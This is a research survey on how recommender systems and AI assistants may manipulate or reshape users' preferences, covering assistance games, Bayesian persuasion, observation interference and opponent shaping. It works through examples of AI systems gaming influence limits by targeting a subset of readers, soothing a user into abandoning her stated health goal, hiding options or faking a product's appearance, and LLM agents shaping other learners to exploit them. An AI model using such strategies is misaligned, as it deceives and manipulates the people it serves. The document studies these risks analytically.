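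Unanimous approval also doesn't guarantee that the person is better off. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. A system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD recommends frightening him because all his possible selves prefer drinking two units to drinking one. Each self compares the two amounts at its own level of anxiety, so the anxiety cancels out. But the man's own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries about water.

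### Governing the path instead of freezing it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that inaction is no answer, because systems that people use every day will shape what they want anyway. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that preferences have layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values, and that people form them partly through interaction. Alignment then becomes a control problem of keeping the path of a person's preferences acceptable, much like keeping an aircraft on course in moving air.

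Their model tracks the outside world, the person's layered preferences θ and her beliefs b. It also separates the system's actions from the interaction structure around them, such as the layout of a page or the way it puts a question, which designers control. The system tries to increase its estimate of her well-being over the whole course of their interaction, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving that works against a long-held value.
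- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, judging by her final preferences, would regret the path.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

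Requiring epistemic integrity would rule out converting the conspiracy viewer if the theories are false, no matter how highly his converted self rated the change. It would not protect Ana if the outrage items were accurate.

Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison for a teaching system. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when the course someone is already on includes addiction or discrimination. Their framework leaves others to choose the distance measures, tolerances and baseline, and they ran no experiments.

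### When the final self is the judge

Ana's feed can satisfy reflective endorsement by shaping the person who does the endorsing. Suppose we measure her regret as the number of extra clicks her final self thinks different items would have earned. If the feed pushes at all ten visits, her final self has a narrow taste. She values the ten outrage items at 7 clicks and ten mixed ones at 3, so she regrets nothing. If the feed always serves, her final self has a broad taste and also regrets nothing. Both plans pass the test, but pushing gets more clicks, 6.5 compared with 5.0.

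The constraint can even encourage early influence. If the feed served six times and then pushed four times, Ana's final self would wish it had pushed sooner, with a regret of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 clicks. Narrowing her taste from the first visit avoids that regret.

Bounding influence can close the gap. Suppose a broad taste counts as 0 and a narrow one as 1, the baseline is always serving, and total influence over the ten visits can be at most 3. This limit alone lets the feed narrow Ana's taste for her last three visits, which requires a first push at the seventh visit and yields 5.3 clicks. Her final self would then regret the six mixed items before that push. If the tolerance for regret is below 2.4 clicks, the two constraints together leave only the plan of always serving, which neither would do alone.

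This works only if the limit applies to each reader. Kanwal and Tran define influence as

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under the system's policy], E[θ_t under the baseline])

where d measures the distance between two average preference states. A feed could satisfy a total limit of 3 by choosing a third of readers like Ana at random, pushing outrage at them from the first visit and serving everyone else. The average taste would be 1/3 at each of the nine later visits, which adds up to 3. The feed would get 5.5 clicks per reader, more than from narrowing everyone's taste late, and the readers it had changed would endorse what happened to them. Similarly, a feed that sent half its centrist readers to the far left and half to the far right would have no measured influence, because the average would stay in the centre. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the whole distribution of preference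 paths and would register both changes.

Kanwal and Tran also set a maximum for Δ(t) at every step, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the constraint limits the distance from the baseline, and a system could reach the maximum in one step. To limit the speed, they would need to cap the increase in Δ from one step to the next.

### Whether behaviour reveals preferences

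All these limits require an estimate of θ, and people show only what they do. The trouble begins with the choice model. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* assumes that the chance of choosing an item rises with e^(β·v), where v is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently she chooses. With two equally prominent items, she picks the better one with probability

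1 / (1 + e^(−β·gap))

where the gap is the difference in value. If β is 1 and the gap is 2, the answer is 88%. If β is 2 and the gap is 1, it is also 88%. When a user starts picking one kind of item more often, her records alone don't show whether she likes it more or has become more consistent. The researchers say that they had to assume a choice model because learning it together with the way preferences change seemed too difficult. A wrong model sometimes gives itself away by predicting choices badly, but two models that predict the same choices cannot be told apart by this test.

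Because θ includes moods and beliefs as well as tastes, hunger or a mistaken belief can look like a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure for learning θ and its dynamics. It groups people who share a preference state and infers one reward function for each group. The procedure assumes that someone already knows each person's state.

Dean and colleagues distinguish hidden quantities that observable data can determine from those it cannot, however much is collected, because different values fit the data equally well. They also cite an experiment whose results contradicted the common assumption that people's enjoyment of each option stays fixed. Researchers can therefore infer from behaviour that something in a person has changed, even when they cannot tell what.

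Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a stricter limit for one kind of hidden state, a bias in how people perceive results. Their user repeatedly picks among several options, each of which succeeds with some fixed probability μ, and learns from what she perceives. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. To her, an option appears to succeed with probability

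uμ + v(1 − μ)

If a user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time appears to work 70% of the time. She then behaves just like an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs whose option does work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their actions cannot tell the two users apart, however long the record.

The theorem applies only to observers who don't know how the options perform, so it doesn't cover a platform that can check whether a product worked or an article was accurate. It also assumes that the bias is fixed. In confirmation bias, the distortion grows with the user's confidence, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation can detect it.

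They do prove that intervention can detect confirmation bias. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. If the biased user starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures can separate the two types with any reliability the observer chooses. However, the observer has to give people bad results on purpose. The test can also fail to detect a fixed bias. For example, a user who misses some successes but always recognises failures reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

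Tests of this kind can also change what they measure. Mixed items are a weak test of whether Ana's taste is broad or narrow, because she clicks on them half the time in one case and 30% of the time in the other. Keeping the chance of error near 5% either way would take about 60 of them. Outrage items separate the two cases much better, and about eight would be enough if seeing them had no effect on her. But in her feed a single outrage item is enough to narrow a broad taste, so by the second item the test might be measuring a taste it had produced.

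## Treating people as agents who respond to reasons

Some philosophers and engineers think AI systems should deal with people more as a friend would. Researchers who infer Ana's taste from her clicks have to show her things and watch what she does, whereas a friend could ask her what she likes. If the friend thought the outrage items were bad for her, he could also tell her why, and she could disagree.

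### The participant attitude and the objective attitude

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether praise and blame would still make sense if earlier causes determined everything people do. His answer rests on a contrast between two attitudes. In the *participant attitude*, we deal with someone as a party to a relationship and care about the intentions behind what they do. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if they did it on purpose, but you will resent it much less. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings also belong to this attitude.

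In the *objective attitude*, we see someone as a case to manage, treat, train or avoid. ("Objective" here means detached and has nothing to do with a training objective.) This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, and we can handle people in their own interest as well as in ours. But Strawson writes that if your attitude to a man is wholly objective, you may talk to him and even negotiate with him, yet "you cannot reason with him" and can at most pretend to.

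Strawson describes taking the objective attitude to a normal adult as concentrating on "how he works" in order to decide one's policy. He was writing about people, and a recommender can't resent anyone, but his description closely fits a system that learns a transition rule and then adopts whatever policy yields the most reward. It also fits well-meant designs. A feed that is penalized for narrowing Ana's taste still handles her, though in her own interest.

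### What it takes to respond to reasons

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, apply theories of autonomy to recommender systems. One of these comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when they grasp the relevant reasons for and against them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza make this precise by looking at the *mechanism* that produces an action, such as deliberation or habit. They keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the person's reasons were different, and set two conditions:

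- **Receptivity.** The mechanism recognises reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, including some moral reasons.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible case where the person has sufficient reason to act differently, the mechanism leads her to act differently for that reason.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, which excludes one that somebody else has implanted in her.

Suppose Ana clicks on a news item meant to provoke outrage because she wants to know what a politician said. She would have skipped it had she known that the quotation was invented, so her click came from a mechanism that responds to reasons. If she is half asleep and would click on any angry face, whatever she knew about the story, her click does not come from such a mechanism. Testing whether knowing the relevant facts would have changed the click can give different results for the same person at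 different times.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas draws a related distinction between communicative and strategic action. People who act communicatively try to reach an understanding. A speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, appropriate and sincere, and her listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Someone who acts strategically tries to bring about a result by whatever means work on the other person. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling, or concealed, as when a salesman poses as an adviser. A chatbot that has learned to give whatever advice wins approval resembles the salesman, because its user takes the advice at face value.

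These ideas support an objection to designs that treat the user as part of the environment. A transition rule records which input leads to which behaviour, and training a policy on it takes no account of whether the input is a good reason for that behaviour. Suppose an accurate report and a fabricated one would each get a click from Ana 60% of the time and would affect her later clicks equally. The system would then assign both reports the same value. If the fabricated one got a click 61% of the time, training would favour it.

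A more detailed model of Ana wouldn't answer the objection that the system treats her as part of its environment rather than as an agent. The system might learn that she checks sources and changes her mind when she sees good evidence, but it would still offer her flattery instead of evidence whenever flattery produced more reward. The objection is therefore about the system's reward at least as much as its model of her.

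### When reasons don't move people

One objection is that people often don't act on reasons. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite decades of research in which surroundings and automatic responses drive even apparently rational choices, and they warn against judging recommenders by the standard of an idealised person free of outside influence. They add that, under theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, it is hard to separate causes of behaviour that undermine autonomy from ordinary influences without being arbitrary. This problem arises for any feed, because some item has to come first and people tend to click on the first item whatever its merits.

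Fischer and Ravizza can accept much of this research, because their test doesn't require people to act on good reasons most of the time. Someone who ignores good advice nine times out of ten can still pass. But a test this easy to pass gives designers little guidance, because a feed could exploit someone's habits for years without destroying her capacity to respond to reasons.

A better reply uses Bonicalzi and colleagues' distinction between two senses of autonomy. One is a set of capacities, such as the ability to reflect on one's motives. The other is a right to be treated as someone who makes her own decisions. A website can violate the right without impairing the capacities, for example by aiming a misleading advertising campaign at experienced users who see through it. If people have this right, evidence that they are easy to sway doesn't justify swaying them.

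Strawson allows the objective attitude at times. We take it towards people with severe mental illness, and we can take it for a while towards anyone, to escape the strains of a relationship, to help with policy or out of curiosity. He thought humans could not sustain it for long with normal adults, but that limit doesn't apply to software.

His mixed cases are more useful to designers. Parents manage a small child while increasingly treating her as responsible, and a psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient so that the suspension will become unnecessary. The designers of a mathematics tutor or a therapy chatbot could defend some management of its users in the same way, if they rewarded the system for leaving people able to do without it.

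### Assistance games

An *assistance game* represents the user as an agent and also changes what the system is rewarded for. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out an influential version. A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ stands for the human's goals. The human knows θ. The robot begins with only a probability for each possible θ, and revises these probabilities as it watches her. An earlier model of the same kind treated the human "as part of the environment", in their words. They make her a second decision-maker because they want to capture her incentive to teach the robot.

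In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and hers is 0.51. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, probably well above it, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 at first, but a robot that takes this to mean she has no strong preference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

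With such a robot, she does better to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. She gives up a little reward to inform the robot, and this works only because she would have made two paperclips if she had strongly preferred them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's conclusions depend on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it observes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that doesn't require a perfectly rational human. In the paper's larger problems, too, the human taught the robot through her actions, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she ended up better off.

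The main argument that assistance games discourage manipulation also rests on the shared reward. A chatbot trained on approval is rewarded when it flatters someone into giving a higher rating. In an assistance game, a rating is only evidence about θ, so approval that the robot gets by deception adds nothing to its reward. This argument assumes that the robot cannot change θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat θ as fixed, but it would not be fixed in Ana's feed.

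For years, researchers could solve only toy versions of these games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Each correct change to a block, by either of them, earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, probably because the clearest early signal was that its guesses were usually wrong. The new method learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead.

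Working with a simulated builder, the new assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

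The assistant's incentives in this experiment also depend on the reward. To give the standard algorithm a clearer signal, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the assistant's own changes. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Both versions model the person in the same way, so the incentive to obstruct her comes only from the change in reward.

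Each participant had a fixed plan to follow, so their goals could not change. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a setup in which one language model would play a person with a written task and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had helped complete it. A chatbot that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge. This protection comes from the objective, and the simulated person could still be part of the transition rule. Once designers fix a model of how the human behaves, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, finding the best assistant is a single-agent problem again.

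### Users who steer their feeds

Users may try to teach a feed even when it earns money from viewing time and so doesn't share their reward. In Cen's music-player experiment, the player chose songs at random for 657 participants, regardless of what they did. Participants who believed the player learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it learned mainly from listening time.

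Some participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently giving up some listening to influence their recommendations. People who had read about listening time used the buttons less than people who had read nothing about the algorithm, although neither group's instructions mentioned buttons, so a wish to please the experimenters doesn't fully explain the results. Because the songs were random, the experiment shows that people try to steer recommendations but not whether they succeed.

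People also try to steer what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who follow and share accounts partly to make their own feeds fit their identities and partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses game theory to analyse such collective efforts.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for steering to work. In this model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part determines how long she stays. Tempting items hold everyone longer, but some users get more value from less tempting ones, such as a listener who wants calm music while she works but is distracted by her favourite singer. The system maximises listening time. It has accurate information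 about how each type of user behaves, so it treats a refusal as evidence of the user's type.

If enough users share her interests, the system recommends calm music from the start, as long as they would refuse the singer often enough. Otherwise she has to refuse him when he comes up, which costs her the value of that item now in return for better recommendations later. If calm music is worth r(b) to her, the singer is worth r(a), and she discounts each later step by γ, refusing pays only when γ · r(b) is greater than r(a). In terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the condition is

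1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If a listener values calm music at 1 and the singer at 0.8, she must look more than five steps ahead to turn him down. If she values the singer at only 0.5, looking two steps ahead is enough. A listener who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the system keeps recommending him.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort, c, and signals that she doesn't want the item. Let ρ be the time that calm music holds her as a fraction of the time the singer does. When c is small enough, the button shortens the horizon she needs by the fraction

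(ρ · r(a) − c) / r(b)

If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music and c is 0.1, the required horizon falls by 30%, from 5 steps to 3.5. The button lets her reveal her type and still enjoy some of the singer's songs, but she must refuse enough of them that recommending him isn't worthwhile. The longer he holds her attention, the more songs she must refuse. If he holds it ten times as long as calm music, even an effortless button shortens the horizon by only 8%, so the button helps least against the most absorbing content.

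This design models users as agents who plan, and the button gives them a new way to influence the system. The system's objective is still engagement, so users have to protect themselves. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. The model therefore covers a feed that caters to Ana's impulses but not one that changes her taste.

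### Saying it in words

Refusing an item is a crude way to communicate. Ana could instead explain in words that she clicks on outrage items late at night and would rather not be drawn to them. That is a *second-order preference*, a preference about which of her preferences she acts on. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such preferences central to his account of what a person is.

Platforms have begun to accept some requests of this kind. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has inferred from the short videos they watch and lets them ask for more or less of each. In 2026, Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people write a post about what they want to see and temporarily adjusts their feed to match.

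The effect of a request depends on how the system uses it. Suppose Ana's taste is already narrow, and she asks for fewer outrage items but still clicks on 70% of those she sees. If her request is just another input to a model that predicts clicks, the feed will keep pushing outrage, because mixed items would get clicks only 30% of the time. If the request limits what the feed may show, she gets mixed items and the platform loses 0.4 clicks per visit. Both versions give Ana a new way to tell the system what she wants, but only the second changes what the system optimises. Even then, requests have the same weakness as Meta's survey of Reels viewers, since Ana might sincerely ask for more outrage once her taste had narrowed.

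People can also say when a request applies. The listener in Shirali's example could ask for calm music only until she finishes work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that weigh a person's values differently in different contexts and let the user switch contexts by choosing a mode or writing an instruction. The paper warns that such a system could have an incentive to manipulate the context. For example, a music service might gain by tempting the listener to leave work mode early.

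### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone choosing between two jobs might form her preference by asking which is more honest, more useful or less dull. A system that learns only which job she prefers misses these considerations. If her preference later changes, the system cannot tell whether she heard a better argument or just got tired of resisting.

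When someone's preferences change because she has learned more or thought harder, a system could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences also change because they drift, because people adapt to what is available, or because people practise an art to learn to appreciate it. In these cases, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information doesn't settle which should count.

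Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose system, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without taking a position on which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. It also respects other people's values, and might refuse to help her harm someone. Such an assistant would help Parfit's reluctant poet find out what a poet's life is like, without pushing him in either direction, and leave the decision to him.

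They argue that common training methods already work partly in this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers for its developer usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it as users, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. Flattering the user is also a less direct way to get a high rating when someone else does the rating, though Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled too.

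Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate the standards for it. Similarly, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes as its ideal a decision that the affected people would agree to. Because working this out in full takes too many resources, the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations that take fewer.

Role norms change the objective, and developers could combine them with almost any model of the user. Their weakness is that a good assistant should let values change only in acceptable ways, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Developers could ask raters to judge, but a rater who sees one conversation, or one visit to a feed, would probably miss a change like Ana's, which shows up only across several visits.

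## Whether an agent model removes the incentive to manipulate

Assistance games and role norms change both what a system is rewarded for and how it represents people, so they can't isolate the effect of the representation. Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect that effect to be small, because adding a reader's goals and reasoning to the diagram of a feed doesn't remove the path from the posts through her opinions to her clicks. But the path only makes an incentive possible, and one might hope that a system would gain nothing by trying to manipulate a person who reasons well.

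### A rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a case where that hope fails. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gains 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor gains 1 from any conviction. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

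The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to question and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result. The judge knows what design he chose and why, and she updates her belief correctly on the result.

Without an investigation, she always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt with probability x when he is innocent. After such a result, the judge's probability of guilt is

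0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor therefore picks 3/7, and the judge convicts with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. She also knows that half of the people she convicts did nothing wrong.

Correct updating does limit the prosecutor. The judge's probability of guilt after the investigation must average 0.3, her starting probability, and it does (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor does best with an investigation that leaves the judge only just persuaded of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits. If she believed every report without asking how he had designed the investigation, he could get a conviction every time. Because she updates correctly, he gets one 60% of the time, which is still twice the 30% he would get if the investigation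 revealed the truth.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains whenever the other person wouldn't already do what he wants and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't change what she does. Many everyday choices meet these conditions. A feed that showed Ana only accurate articles, and told her how it chose them, could still select the ones that make her just willing to pay for a subscription.

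It is less clear that the prosecutor manipulates anyone. He tells no lies, and he doesn't bypass the judge's ability to weigh evidence, which works perfectly throughout. She is also no worse off than she would be without him. Without his investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. She is right equally often with it, because she correctly convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and correctly acquits another 40%.

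But she is no better off either, although an investigation that revealed the truth would have made her right every time. The defendants have a stronger complaint. Without the investigation, the judge convicts no innocent people, but with it, she wrongly convicts 30% of all defendants. "No worse off" therefore applies only to the judge, and only in comparison with having no investigation. Her own complaint is about the prosecutor's aim, because he reasoned with her honestly but chose the evidence to raise his conviction rate.

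A judge who could bind herself in advance would do better, because acting strategically protects her here in a way that accurate beliefs don't. If she refused to convict when the probability of guilt was below 90%, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of cases, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. She would have to keep to the rule even when guilt was 60% likely and convicting looked like the better choice, much as Shirali's listener has to refuse her favourite singer.

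The model leaves out two features of real feeds. Users rarely know how a feed selects items, so they can't discount its choices as the judge does. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume the persuader can't change the other person's payoffs, so their result applies to changes in a reader's beliefs but not in her tastes. For both reasons, the judge is probably harder to exploit than Ana.

### Putting the human back into the environment

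In an assistance game, the human is a second player, and the robot shares her goals without knowing what they are. To train the robot, designers still have to specify how she behaves. Her policy π_H gives the probability that she takes each action a_H in situation s when her goals are θ. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once π_H is fixed, finding the robot's best response is a single-agent problem.

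The reduction takes one line. Let T be the game's rule for what happens after both players act, and average over what the human might do:

p(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

Summing over her actions leaves a transition rule for the robot's actions a_R that includes the human. The robot can see the situation and her past actions but not θ, so this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. It has the same form as Kasirzadeh and Evans's news feed, where a hidden θ also affects clicks that the system can see. The notice for a University of Cambridge reading-group talk, *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, introduces assistance games as a way to "model the human as a part of the environment".

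An AI assistant can also be modelled as part of a human's environment. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) does this to study what the human can infer about the world while the assistant is acting in it. Anyone who plans around another party's fixed habits can model that party in the same way, which suggests that being included in someone's transition rule is not insulting in itself.

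The assistant differs from a feed because its reward depends on the person's own goals. If it is rewarded when a student gets the grade she wants, it has no reason to flatter her about her essay, even if it correctly predicts that she would prefer flattery to an honest view.

That protection depends on the assistant being unable to change the person's goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but it fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well without this restriction. Once an assistant can change the person, "her own goals" no longer identifies a single reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy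 food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health brings more reward than nagging her about her diet. She ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. The assistant is serving the goals she has by then, and an accurate model of her mind would only help it soothe her more effectively.

A good model of the person also matters when the system is rewarded for her own payoff. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose among options while she is still learning what they pay. The robot's reward was always her payoff, but its assumptions about her varied. A robot that correctly modelled her as a learner improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option and made only occasional slips could leave her worse off than no help, because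 it mistook her experiments for preferences.

### When an assistant with the right goals hides things

Even an assistant that fully shares the human's goals may do best by controlling what she sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

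Their main example concerns a programmer who needs to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She asks her computer for a list of available versions. Only some of these work with the other software on the machine, and the assistant has this information, but she doesn't. The assistant can remove any versions from the list, and both receive a payoff of 1 if she installs one that works. If four versions are available and one works, a full list gives her a one-in-four chance of choosing it, so the best assistant deletes the other three.

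The assistant knows something the programmer doesn't and has no way to tell her, so it communicates by deleting versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, or can send the human messages freely, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. They also distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. If the programmer knows that the assistant always deletes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at the level of the whole policy.

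They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, even if she is less certain than she might have been. But the trick also works if the programmer doesn't know the policy. If she takes the list at face value, she installs the right version and wrongly believes the others are unavailable.

Another example from Emmons and colleagues looks more like a trick on the user. She is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand. Both machines on offer use ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, watch which she picks, and use what it learns to schedule her later jobs. She benefits in the long run from a choice that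 was partly fake. If she and the assistant could send each other messages, the trick would be unnecessary, since she could just say what she prefers. They doubt that this always solves the problem in practice, because communication takes time and sometimes leads to misunderstandings.

Human error supplies a further reason to hide things, which can remain when neither side has private information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better, so on average she expects it to be worth 4. Like the users in the choice model of the earlier penalty experiments, she makes more mistakes when the gap in value is small. With the consistency parameter β at 1, her expected result is:

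- with the summary, 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93
- with the manual, (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7) / 2 ≈ 3.86

The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. Few people would object, but the same reasoning can also favour taking a choice away from a human. In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had an assistant hide some of five products before a human chose one. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product, and the assistant saw the second for two of them. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four products, which left her no choice and raised the average value from 1.00 to about 1.21. When the human chose more carefully, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew, and an assistant with no private information could only do harm by hiding any.

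In all these cases the assistant has the right objective, and in most of them it models the human's reasoning closely. It still hides or fakes information when that is the most effective option. Someone who thinks people are entitled to see the full list, or to make their own mistakes with the manual, also needs a rule limiting how the assistant pursues its objective. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes and letting them override it.

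### Learners that steer other learners

In games between learning programs, engineers have gone further and modelled the other player as someone who changes in response to experience. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA for short, that takes the opponent's next lesson into account. If x and y are the settings of the two players' policies, an ordinary learner adjusts x to raise its expected reward V₁(x, y). A LOLA learner raises

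V₁(x, y + Δy)

where Δy is the change the opponent will make when it next learns. Since Δy depends on how the LOLA player behaves, the LOLA player can choose its behaviour to teach the opponent something useful. *LOQA* (2024), one of many successors, defines this *opponent shaping* as steering the other player throughout its learning.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a LOLA player learns to reciprocate. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the other player does, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. Suppose the first player reciprocates, so that each time the second cooperates, the first player's chance of cooperating in the next round rises by k. If we ignore later rounds, the second player loses 1 point by cooperating and gets back 2k on average, so it learns to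 cooperate when k is above 1/2. A first player that treats the second as fixed counts only the points it loses by reciprocating, so it learns to set k to zero. A LOLA player also counts the 2 points it gains whenever the second player learns to cooperate, so it learns to reciprocate.

Ordinary learners reliably end up defecting against each other in this game. Two LOLA players tend to learn tit-for-tat, where each cooperates if the other has just cooperated. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) points out that self-interested players can reach the best joint outcome this way. However, *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA players as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape its opponent without having to adapt to being shaped.

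Later work removed the explicit model of how the opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. An ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode. A "shaper" updated only after five episodes, so its training counted rewards that arrived after the other player had changed. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. Shapers led ordinary learners into positions the shapers could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and towards outcomes that were better for both players in two cooperative games.

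These experiments are weaker evidence about agent models than they first appear. Garcia Segura and colleagues write the shaper's task as a partially observable decision process whose state includes the other player's parameters, so the shaper still treats the other player as part of the environment. The shaper differs from an ordinary learner mainly in its longer horizon and its extra record of the past, and a longer horizon also made narrowing Ana's taste worthwhile. The other players are also programs in games with two moves, which makes them very different from a person reading the news.

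The LOLA paper compares LOLA with earlier methods that also predicted the opponent's next update, but took that update as given and learned the best response to it. Both approaches model the opponent as a learner, but only LOLA calculates how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns and counts the effect on its own return. Taking the update as given resembles how a path-specific objective treats a person's preferences.

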